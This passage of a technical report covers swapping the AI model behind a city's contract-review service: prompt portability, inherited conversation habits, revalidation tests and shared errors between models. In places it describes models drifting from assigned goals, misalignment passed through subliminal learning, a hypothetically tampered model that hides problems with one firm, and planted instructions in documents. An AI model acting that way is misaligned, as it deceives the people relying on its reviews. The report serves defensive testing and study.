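The database accepts both sets of filters without an error. But the new model has also put an underscore in the value, and no contract's service is spelled that way, so the employee concludes that the city has no such contracts. Nothing in the prompt limited the rule to column names. The old model happened to apply it only to them, and the city's engineers had no reason to notice that they were relying on this.

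### Prompts tuned for one model

Developers usually refine a prompt by trial and error on one model, so it ends up suiting that model best. In 2025 Wang and colleagues called the loss of performance on other models "Model Drifting". Vera Zúñiga (2026) reviews this and earlier work in *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points*, including a 2022 experiment in which Lu and colleagues put the same examples into a prompt in different orders. Each order's performance on one model had almost no correlation (0.05) with its performance on a much larger one.

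A prompt tuned for one model can still work better on another model than an untuned prompt. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned for DeepSeek-V3 usually beat the original prompts on Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 as well, but by a smaller margin, and in a few cases they did worse. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), results on chess puzzles depended on the two models involved. Using another model's prompt improved accuracy in 31 of 49 pairings, reduced it in 16 and made no difference in two.

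The most optimistic evidence comes from *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), in which researchers cut the examples in a prompt down to the minimum one model needed, then ran the shortened prompt on five other models. The paper describes successful transfer as "the common case", but one prompt, cut down for a Qwen model, failed on all five.

Average accuracy can change little even when many answers change. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested 11 models on 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another, giving each model prompts tuned for the others. Average accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, equivalent to about six questions, but nearly 10 percent of the answers changed, or about 38.

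### Two companies' migrations

Tursio sells software that turns questions in ordinary language into database searches. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company moved this software between OpenAI models. Each question triggers 33 calls to a language model on average, so small error rates add up. If a new model got one call in a thousand wrong, independently of the others, about 3 percent of questions would involve a mistake.

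Tursio built its product on GPT-4-32k in 2023. OpenAI gave a year's notice before retiring that model, but only three months' notice for GPT-4.5-preview, which Tursio used next. Tursio's prompts had passed every test on GPT-4-32k, but the same prompts passed only 98 percent on GPT-4.1 and 97.3 percent on GPT-4.5-preview. Both newer models invented columns that did not exist and left out filters that a question only implied. GPT-4.1 also confused column names with values and sometimes split values with underscores. GPT-4.5-preview sometimes wrote a message where the program expected data, which at least caused an error that engineers could see.

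OpenAI had warned that GPT-4.1 follows instructions more literally and infers fewer unstated rules, so Tursio's engineers wrote the rules out. Their prompts grew from a few lines to about a page. The new filter prompt, for example, specifies that column names take underscores while values should match the question's wording. With the new prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test.

For later migrations, the company drew 110 questions from its customers' real use and sorted them into easy, moderate and hard. Engineers run these on the new model, use the supplier's guide to rewrite the prompts for the tasks that fail, and repeat until everything passes. They then run the product's ordinary tests, and if any fail, they add to the 110 questions and start again. The first migration took a couple of months, and the procedure has cut that to a couple of weeks.

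The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the engineers kept changing the prompts until those tests passed. A fairer test would include questions held back until the prompts were final.

Verint, which sells customer-service software, had a product much like the city's contract service. It reads passages, then either answers with citations or flags that it cannot answer, and it handles about 5.3 million chats a month. It ran on Claude 3 Haiku, which was nearing retirement. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) report that the company has had to replace retiring models roughly every 12 months, and they describe a six-step procedure for doing this.

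| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1. Select models that pass internal checks on bias, privacy, licensing and cost | 11 models qualified |
| 2. Drop models that cannot keep to the required output format | Two GPT-OSS models dropped out |
| 3. Count "I don't know" answers and compare correctness with the old model | Results fed into step 4 |
| 4. Drop models that are slower, answer less often or may be less accurate | Nova Micro, Nova Lite, Gemma 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped out |
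| 5. Check the style of the answers | Qwen3-32B dropped out with its reasoning mode on, but stayed in with it off |
| 6. Choose models that cover every region and function | Qwen3-32B became the main model, with Nova 2 Lite for files |

The test used 200 questions from each of two public collections and a smaller set of the company's own. Three people graded 146 answers by hand to see how far they could trust language models to grade automatically. They dropped one public collection because it produced too few wrong answers to test the graders. On the company's own questions, the best grader passed 90.5 percent of the correct answers, but also 37.5 percent of the wrong ones.

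Verint corrected for this with Bayes' theorem. If correct and wrong answers are equally likely before grading, the chance that an answer is correct is:

if the grader passes it: 0.905 / (0.905 + 0.375) ≈ 0.71

if the grader fails it: 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.625) ≈ 0.13

If a new model's answers pass 10 percentage points more often than the old one's, its estimated accuracy is only just under 6 points higher, because each extra point in the pass rate adds about 0.58 points. The company also allowed for uncertainty in the grader's error rates. But the method assumes that those rates are the same for every model, which would be false if the grader favored a certain writing style.

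After this correction, Qwen3-32B's rate of correct answers was about 10 points higher than Claude 3 Haiku's on the company's own questions and 6 points higher on the public ones. It was also faster and cheaper. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored higher still, but it cost more and was not available in every region.

Verint then tried three ways of adapting its prompt to Nova 2 Lite, but none clearly improved the results. Amazon's automatic tool lowered the results on the public questions by about 3 points.

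The old prompt worked well for Verint but failed for Tursio. One likely reason is that Verint tested every candidate model with the old prompt and kept the ones that did well. Verint's answers also go to people, and a change in wording causes fewer problems for a person than for a database. An owner with only one approved substitute cannot choose a model to suit the prompt, and should plan to rewrite prompts as Tursio did.

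### Taking over in the middle of a conversation

A new model in a live service may also have to continue conversations that its predecessor started. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested this with nine models from five developers. One model wrote every turn of a conversation except the last, and another wrote the last. They ran all 72 ordered pairs of models on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks, and compared each result with the final model's score when it wrote the whole conversation itself.

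In the CoQA benchmark, the model answers ten questions about a passage, and the score measures how many words its last answer shares with the correct one. In Multi-IF, each of three turns adds requirements, such as a format or a keyword, and the model succeeds only if it meets all of them.

| Benchmark | Range of effects | Switches with a statistically significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| CoQA | About −4 to +4 points | 16 of 72 |
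| Multi-IF | About −8 to +13 points | 18 of 72 |

Most switches had no clear effect, but some effects are real, because there were more significant results than the about four out of 72 that chance alone would produce. GPT-5-nano gained 13 points on Multi-IF when it finished conversations by Claude Sonnet 4.5, though some of that gain may come from the better model's earlier turns, which also count toward the score. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost nearly 8 points when it took over from GPT-5-nano.

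The CoQA losses are more worrying because the final model could still read the passage. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 4.5 points when it took over from GPT-5-nano. Khraishi and colleagues think that models sometimes treat earlier answers as settled and stay consistent with them instead of checking the source. In the city's service, the old model might have told an employee that a contract has no limit on price rises. The new model might then repeat this even though the clause that sets a limit is in the text it was given.

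An agent that takes over from another inherits unfinished work as well as a conversation. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) had coding agents switch between a cheaper, weaker model and a stronger one partway through fixing real software faults. The new model received either the full record of its predecessor's work or only the files as its predecessor had left them. The table shows how much of the gap in success rate between the two models each method recovered. Zero means the agent did no better than the weaker model working alone, and 100 means it matched the stronger one.

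| Takeover | Full record and files | Files only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Opus 4.7 | 47 | 64 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to the stronger Sol | 36 | 84 |
| Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | 50 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna | 79 | 53 |

A strong model did better without the weak model's record, while a weak model benefited from the strong one's. For the Claude pair, discarding both Haiku's record and its changes to the files was even better. Opus solved 69 percent of the tasks at an average cost of $1.61 when it continued from Haiku's full record. It would have solved 79 percent for $0.90, including Haiku's cost, by starting again from the original files. An owner who suspects tampering should start again anyway, since the old model may have changed the files.

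### How habits pass from one model to the next

Behavior transfer occurs when a new model adopts habits from the history its predecessor left behind. Choi, Hwang and colleagues measured it in *New Model, Old Habits* (October 2026), using agents that work through 641 series of linked tasks. In Web Shopping, an agent buys six compatible products one at a time from a shared budget. In Travel Planning, it adds people one by one to a group trip on which some of them share meals or hotels. In Web Search, it answers partial questions leading up to a difficult final one.

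The researchers switched models once in each run, after about a quarter, half or three-quarters of the tasks, and gave the new model the whole history, including the old model's written reasoning. They paired the small Qwen3.5-4B with two stronger models, Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They also paired Qwen3.5-27B with Gemma-4-31B, which is closer to it in ability, and tested every pair in both directions.

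For each habit, such as the length of a search query, they calculated how far the new model had moved toward the old one:

*π* = (*v*(X→Y) − *v*(Y)) / (*v*(X) − *v*(Y))

Here *v*(X) is the old model's average when it works from its own history, and *v*(Y) is the new model's. *v*(X→Y) is the new model's average after it takes over the old one's history. Suppose the city's old model writes search queries of 10 words on average and the new one writes queries of 4 words. After the takeover, the new model's queries average 8.5 words:

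*π* = (8.5 − 4) / (10 − 4) = 0.75

The new model's query length has moved three-quarters of the way from its original value to the old model's. *π* would be 0 if the queries had stayed at 4 words and 1 if they had reached the old model's 10. It would be 1.25 at 11.5 words, which is past the old model's length, and −0.1 at 3.4 words, a small move in the opposite direction.

In Web Shopping, the small Qwen model normally used about 4 words per query and the large one about 8. After a takeover, each wrote queries close to the other's usual length (*π* was 0.94 for the small model and 0.85 for the large one). The large model also picked up a less careful habit from the small one's history. With its own history, the large model mentioned checking or confirming something in 32 percent of its calls, compared with 25 percent for the small model. With the small model's history, it did so about as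 rarely as the small model (*π* = 0.99).

The new model's performance also tended to shift toward that of the model it replaced. Choi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between the change in the new model's success rate after a takeover and how much better or worse the old model was. To check whether this was because weak models leave more mistakes behind, such as a product that fits nothing else, the researchers looked only at runs in which both histories had succeeded and failed on the same tasks. The correlation was still 0.91.

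These correlations are somewhat inflated because both quantities subtract the new model's own score, so any chance error in that score shifts them in the same direction. The effects also shrank when the two histories had the same successes and failures. For the large Qwen model taking over from the small one in Web Shopping, this matching reduced the loss from 33 points to 15. Earlier mistakes therefore probably explain much of the damage, although habits seem to matter as well. The matched runs do not completely separate the two causes, because two histories that fail on the same task can still contain different wrong purchases.

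The researchers then tried editing the history. In one version, they removed the old model's reasoning but kept its actions and their results. In another, they replaced the record of each task with a summary but kept the user's original request word for word. These are average success rates across the three kinds of task, in percent.

| Takeover | New model's own history | Full history | Reasoning removed | Summaries |
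|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B to Qwen3.5-27B | 43.3 | 23.7 | 25.3 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B to DeepSeek | 49.8 | 38.6 | 38.2 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.5-4B | 12.2 | 28.6 | 12.5 | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek to Qwen3.5-4B | 12.2 | 28.2 | 15.1 | 16.9 |

Both kinds of editing reduced behavior transfer, but whether this helped depended on which model was stronger. A strong model taking over from a weak one did best with summaries, though still worse than with its own history. A weak model more than doubled its score with a strong model's full history, but editing that history removed most of the gain.

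For agents that switch back and forth between a weaker and a stronger model, the researchers summarized only what the weaker model had written, and only when the stronger one took over. In all 16 comparisons, this worked better than passing on the full history. To do the same, an owner has to record which model wrote each part of the history.

### Whether a distrusted model's habits would spread

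Choi and colleagues compared weaker and stronger models, none of which had been compromised. We can therefore only infer that a new model would pick up harmful habits from a distrusted predecessor.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest direct evidence. The researchers told models to maximize profit for a simulated investment fund while messages pressed them to favor the environment. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, gradually gave in, while seven newer models resisted. The researchers then had each newer model continue from a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly drifted further. Some others recognized the original goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to maximizing profit.

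A model that resisted pressure on its own could therefore still follow a bad example. But the effect was much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where most models recovered after taking over. The experiment also measured obedience rather than harm. In the emergency room, the models were told to put insured patients first, so treating the sickest first counted as "drift".

Together, these experiments make it plausible that a distrusted model's habits would spread to at least some successors. If an intruder had altered the city's old model so that it never reported problems with one firm, its history would contain dozens of favorable reviews of that firm. The new model might accept the reviews as fact or learn from them not to look closely.

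Summaries of the history would help with the habit but could preserve the false reviews. The city would do better to give the new model only the employees' requests and the original contracts, and have it redo the reviews. This is more expensive than passing on the history and loses whatever the old model got right, but it is worth doing when the old model may have been lying. If the supplier has merely retired a good model, the city should probably keep the history.

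### Following rules under pressure

A new model may also follow rules differently when it inherits no history from a predecessor. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (November 2026), Kang, Hsu and colleagues gave three models the same role description, rules and invented memories of resisting pressure. Each model went through 96 scenarios from 12 regulated fields five times in each of four setups, for a total of 5,760 runs. In each run, the model first stated how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then chose what to do in a specific case, and chose again after someone pushed back.

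After the pushback, Gemma followed the rules in 97.1 percent of runs, DeepSeek in 94.5 percent and GLM in 93.8 percent.

| Models exchanged | Difference in compliance | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GLM and Gemma | 3.3 points | 0.7 to 6.2 |
| Gemma and DeepSeek | 2.5 points | 0.1 to 5.3 |
| GLM and DeepSeek | 0.7 points | −1.8 to 3.5 |

Compliance changed measurably for two of the three pairs, but not for GLM and DeepSeek. The difference between Gemma and DeepSeek is barely significant, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. The result for GLM and DeepSeek does not show that the two are interchangeable. Each broke the rules in roughly 6 percent of runs, but if they did so in different scenarios, replacing one with the other would fix the old violations and introduce about as many new ones, leaving the average almost unchanged.

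Asking the models about their intentions would have revealed none of this. In every run, each model promised strong or absolute compliance.

The role description and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but made no measurable difference to the other two models. Instructions that improve one model's compliance may therefore have no effect on its replacement, even if engineers copy them exactly. Kang and colleagues also told the models that their "backend infrastructure" had changed and that they should hold to their principles, but this had no clear effect.

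### What to test after a swap

A revalidation plan needs to start with a comparison of the old and new models on the same questions. For example, the city could test both on 200 questions about its contracts.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 174 | 10 |
| Old model wrong | 14 | 2 |

The new model answers 188 questions correctly, four more than the old one, so it is better overall. But it gets ten questions wrong that the old model got right, and someone should read all ten. If eight of them concern the termination of contracts, the city has found a problem that the overall score doesn't show. The city should also run the old model twice, as Kang and colleagues did with theirs, because some answers change between runs of the same model.

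The plan also has to cover behavior that a set of ordinary questions would miss.

| Behavior | A test for the city's service | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the output | Pass answers to the real lookup program and database | A valid answer that finds the wrong clause |
| Admitting ignorance | Ask questions that the contracts do not settle | A confident answer |
| Refusing too much | Ask about the poisons in a pest-control contract | A refusal |
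| Refusing too little | Ask for a file on a contractor's private life | A file |
| Planted instructions | Add a contract that tells models to praise the supplier | Praise |
| Pressure | Have a "manager" insist on skipping the human review | An answer sent without review |
| Takeover | Replay old conversations and let the new model continue | A repeated mistake of the old model |

Refusal tests need both requests the model should refuse and requests it should answer, because a model that refuses everything would pass a test with only the first kind. A lower rate of "I don't know" answers is also ambiguous. On Verint's own questions, the rate fell from 11.7 percent with Claude 3 Haiku to 3.2 percent with Qwen3-32B. That is an improvement if the passages contain the answers, but if they don't, it would mean more guessing.

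The city should score safety separately from accuracy, because ten more correct answers about cleaning contracts do not make up for one file on somebody's private life. It could require the new model to pass every safety test that the old one passed, and have a person decide on any exception. If the city distrusted the old model, that standard is too low, and the new model should also have to pass tests that the old one failed.

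Detecting rare failures takes many tests. If a new model passes 300 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At 1,000 requests a day, a 1 percent failure rate would mean about ten failures a day.

A test's wording can also affect how a model behaves. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, gave models economic games with the same payoffs but different descriptions. A model's behavior under some descriptions often failed to predict its behavior under another. The study varied the wording, not the model, but its result limits what any fixed set of tests can prove. The city should word its most important tests in several ways and hold some of them back while engineers adjust the prompts.

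If an agent has a long-term memory, that needs testing too. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, recommend testing the new model with the old memory before the change and keeping the original history, where policy allows, in case the notes prove inadequate. Kang and colleagues report that memories in a fixed format transferred reliably, while compressed notes in ordinary language shifted accuracy by 9 to 13 points, depending on the direction of the change. If a city keeps only its old model's notes, the new model may not be able to use them well.

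Most of these tests can run well in advance, but replaying conversations can't, because the city's stored conversations change every day. Khraishi and colleagues recommend replaying them before any planned switch, then recording which model writes each turn and watching the first turns after the new model takes over.

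## Finding the faulty component and choosing a replacement without the same fault

Comparing an old model with a new one helps only if the model is at fault. The city's citations of missing clauses, for example, may come from an outdated index or from the lookup program.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, measured how hard it is to find the cause of a failure in systems of several AI agents. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems. They call a step decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success, and they blame the earliest such step. Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling the failures, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their labels.

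On the same task, GPT-4o named the right agent 53.5 percent of the time when it read the whole log at once, and the right step 14.2 percent of the time when it read one step at a time. Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked several of them directly in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a more elaborate method. The table gives the best score from each paper, in percent.

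| Source | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o without the correct answer | 51 | 17 | 53 | 9 |
| Zheng and colleagues, best 2026 model | 67 | 52 | 82 | 39 |
| *Adaptive Influence Graphs*, with Opus 5 | 71 | 55 | 64 | 29 |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because Zheng and colleagues tested on part of the dataset. An owner replacing a component mainly needs to know which agent failed, and the scores for that are higher. Looking at many failures together also helps. On the long logs, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods identified the agent that failed most often, even though they got many individual cases wrong.

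A method can score well at locating the faulty step without identifying what caused the failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied customer-service agents that had failed without any error message. A rule that always blamed the last step, without reading the log, was right 67 to 96 percent of the time. Most of these agents had given up, so by convention the step labeled as faulty was near the end. Replays found a step after which success was no longer possible in only 66 of 596 failures. Many failures may therefore have no single step to blame, and *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that experts can reasonably disagree about which steps caused a failure.

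### Exchanging parts to find the fault

Because the system is modular, the city can replace one component at a time and rerun the questions that failed, for example 40 questions that produced wrong citations. This is a more direct test than reading logs.

| Wrong citations out of 40 | Existing model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Existing index | 38 | 35 |
| Index rebuilt from current contracts | 4 | 3 |

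Two wrong answers come out right when rerun with nothing changed, because a model's answers vary. Changing the model fixes three more, while rebuilding the index fixes 34. The city should rebuild the index and keep its model.

This test can mislead if both models have the same fault. Suppose both misread clauses that begin with "unless". Changing the model would then fix almost nothing, and the city might wrongly blame the index. The city can check for this by giving a clerk the same passages that the models received. If the clerk finds the right answer in them, the index retrieved the right passages and both models are at fault.

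### Checking which model is answering

The city also needs to know which model it is testing. A remote service can report one model's name and run another, perhaps a cheaper one. After the city drops a model, a gateway with an old fallback setting could still send it some requests.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines ways to detect whether a supplier has switched models, without access to the supplier's systems. One difficult case is a quantized copy, in which the supplier has rounded the model's weights to save memory. On a common test of general knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 percent and its quantized copy scored 77.8 percent. The switch matters to an owner who has tested only the original, because rounding may affect the model's safety.

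| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model its name | A model from another company | A model with hidden instructions to give a false name |
| Train a classifier on writing style | Another model (about 98 percent accuracy) or a smaller one from the same series (about 80) | A quantized copy (about 50, no better than guessing) |
| Compare many answers with a reference copy's | Some complete switches | A switch that affects only a fifth of requests |
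| Run a known benchmark | A much weaker model | A service that recognizes test questions and sends only those to the real model |
| Compare the probabilities the model gives each word | Even small changes to the weights | Any model whose supplier withholds the probabilities or the weights |

Checking whether outputs match exactly does not work either. Cai and colleagues set two models to always choose the most probable word, but the answers from commercial services never fully matched those from copies the researchers ran themselves, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

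The strongest check discussed uses a secure area of the processor, which signs a statement of the code and weights it has loaded. The customer compares this statement with a published hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's file. In one trial with 64 simultaneous requests, this protection reduced output by only about 3 percent. But the supplier has to offer it, and the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

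More recent work examines resellers, which pass customers' requests on to a model supplier. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audits whether resellers serve the models they advertise, and the test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also estimates what share of requests a reseller has switched to a different model. These tests need a trustworthy reference to compare against, and resellers may learn to evade them. For example, *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) cites GhostPrint, a method that trains a weaker model to imitate the patterns that identify a stronger one.

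If the city rents a closed model, its best reference is usually the supplier's own service. The city can save answers from the week it approved the model and compare later answers with them. This would show whether the model had changed noticeably since approval, but it would not reveal tampering from before approval.

### Independent programs that failed together

An owner who has found the faulty model needs a substitute that doesn't fail in the same way. Choosing one from another company seems the obvious precaution. Software engineers once relied on similar reasoning in N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently.

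In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After every program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran them all on a million more and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

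Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two of those tests eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, we would expect about 126 joint failures from their individual failure rates, a tenth as many.

The students made the same mistakes without copying from each other. Four of them separately assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is untrue when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and programs from different universities failed together. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

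The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Some supporters of N-version programming criticized it, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had described it inaccurately. Knight and Leveson concluded only that multiple versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that they are useless.

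### What correlated errors mean for a substitute

Correlated errors are errors that two models make on the same inputs more often than chance would produce. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two models' error rates, and *ρ* the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they are independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the share of inputs on which both are wrong:

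*P*(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If each model errs on 10 percent of inputs independently, both err on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent. With a correlation of 0.5, both err on:

0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5 percent

The substitute therefore repeats 55 percent of the old model's errors. The two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, including 55 that both get wrong. Switching removes 45 errors and introduces 45 others that the city's reviewers have never seen.

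| Error correlation | Both models wrong | Old errors the substitute repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 32.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 0.75 | 7.75% | 77.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

A more accurate substitute also helps. If the new model is wrong on 5 percent of inputs and the correlation stays at 0.5, it repeats about 38 percent of the old model's errors. That is nearly as good as keeping the old accuracy and halving the correlation.

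### How similar the errors of real models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent by chance. On a second set, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

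Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often (by about 7 points on one set and 2 on the other), and so did models with the same basic design. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. The strongest candidates to replace a model may therefore be the most likely to repeat its errors.

Later studies found anything from almost no correlation to a very high one.

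| Source | Task | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues | Judging whether claims are true | 0.36 within a model family, 0.26 across families |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) | Nine models judging the same items | 0.39 on average, from 0.16 to 0.60 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) | Rough numerical estimates | 0.59 between different models |
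| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) | Forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.74 to 0.82 |
| *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) | 62 tasks | 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, 0.90 on average among a group of weaker models |

The formula above applies only to the first two rows, because they score answers as right or wrong, while the other rows compare the size of errors. If two models each err on 10 percent of inputs, a correlation of 0.26 means that the substitute repeats about a third of the old model's errors, and 0.39 means that it repeats about 45 percent. The forecasting figures are probably high partly because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, though the paper puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at only 0.1 to 0.3.

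Changing to another model family may help less than the lower correlation suggests. Gorbett and colleagues used two methods to read the models' judgments from their internal activity. With one method, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8 percent of false claims, compared with 8.9 percent for models from different families. With the other, the rates were 8.4 percent for the same family and 8.9 percent for different families. Rates for individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5 to 29 percent, so an owner learns more by testing the actual pair than by checking which companies made the models.

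Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to do some of this without an answer key. They had 38 models respond to open-ended prompts and measured how well each pair's responses compressed together, after allowing for length and the characters used. Pairs whose responses had less structure in common tended to share fewer wrong answers on unrelated tests. Groups of five models chosen for having less structure in common gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other equally capable groups. The effect is modest, but an owner could use the measurement to decide which candidates to test first.

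The city can also look for contradictions by asking both models whether a contract allows a price rise and, separately, whether it forbids one. If both models answer yes to both questions, the city knows they share an error without reading the contract. Gorbett and colleagues use such pairs of questions to calculate a minimum rate of shared error. But the test misses a shared error if each model's two answers are wrong but consistent with each other.

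### How one model inherits another's fault

Two models can share a fault because they learned from the same data. If hundreds of websites misstate a rule about public contracts, models from competing companies may all learn the mistake. Models can also share a fault because different companies took the same base model, trained it further and sold it under their own names. In Kim and colleagues' data, two Llama models, one apparently built on the other, gave the same answer on 97 percent of the questions they both got wrong.

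A developer can also train a new model, the student, on answers written by an existing one, the teacher. The student may learn the teacher's visible mistakes, though the developer can try to filter these out of the answers. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) showed that a student can also acquire traits that do not appear in the data.

Researchers told a teacher model that it loved owls, then had it continue sequences of random-looking numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers and trained a student model on the rest. The student had never received the instruction about owls, but it often named the owl as its favorite animal. The same effect occurred with misaligned behavior.

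Cloud and colleagues found that the effect depended on the teacher and student having the same base model. Their theoretical explanation is that when a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, learning to imitate the teacher's outputs also makes it more like the teacher in other respects. Training on the same numbers need not do this to a student with different starting weights.

Researchers have since disputed how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed it to LoRA, a common training method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and usually weakened or disappeared when they changed the student's standing instructions after training.

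In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) corrected part of that result by adjusting the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, separately for each size of addition. A student with the smallest addition then named the cat as its favorite animal 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for one whose weights were all trainable. But students whose weights were all trainable also acquired the preference if they had far more data. Small additions and large datasets are both common in commercial training, so the effect could also occur there.

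A different base model still gives considerable protection. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student with the same base model as its teacher improved by about 17 points at counting letters after training on unrelated answers from a teacher skilled at the task. A student with a different base model scored 9.5 percent, close to its comparison model's 9.3 percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of animal preferences between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.

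Using a different model family does not fully prevent a teacher model's preferences from passing to its student. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials with small models and counted the students that came to favor the teacher's preferred animal more than every comparison student did. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 percent of students met this standard, with a median rise of 35 percentage points in the probability of naming the animal. Between Pythia and OLMo models, 14 percent did, with a median rise of 2.5 points. Ordinary text may transmit preferences more strongly than numbers do. Feng and colleagues review experiments in which preferences passed between model families through filtered answers, and later work found that these answers still contained subtle traces of the preference.

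The city could cause this problem itself by fine-tuning the new model on the 5,000 approved answers to keep the old style, because the old model wrote those answers. If an intruder had altered the old model to favor one firm, fine-tuning might pass that preference to the new model even if the city deleted every mention of the firm, especially if both models came from the same base. The new model can also pick up habits from conversation history. Clearing the history removes those habits, but it doesn't undo the changes that fine-tuning makes to the model's weights.

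Using the old model only to grade training text may be no safer than having it write the text. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment passed from a teacher model to student models even when the students wrote their own training text and the teacher only scored it. The city would do better to have clerks write a smaller set of examples from the contracts.

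### Whether the substitute needs to be independent

An owner could reply that a replacement does not need to be independent of the old model. The city is removing a model because of a particular fault, and the new one only has to lack that fault. If an intruder altered one supplier's weights, a rival's model may misread the same badly drafted clauses and still be free of the intruder's change. Error correlations mostly measure ordinary mistakes, so they are weak evidence of whether two models share the effects of tampering.

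This reply is right when the owner knows what the fault is, but it is weaker after tampering, when the owner may have seen only some of the symptoms. So the evidence the city needs depends on why it is removing the model.

| Reason for removal | Useful records | Useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Invents clauses | Few | The questions the old model failed, plus new ones of the same kind |
| Someone altered the weights | Base model, later training, teachers, dated hashes | Identical contracts with only the firm's name changed |
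| Follows instructions planted in contracts | Few | New contracts with planted instructions |
| Supplier withdrew the model | Owners, cloud provider and country of both suppliers | A trial run with the old supplier cut off |

For the second row, if a new model treats both contracts alike in each of 200 such pairs, the city can be 95 percent confident that the model favors the firm in fewer than 1.5 percent of cases like these. But an intruder could have made the favoritism depend on a rare phrase that none of the 200 pairs contains. Tests can't cover every possible phrase, so the city also needs to know where the model came from.

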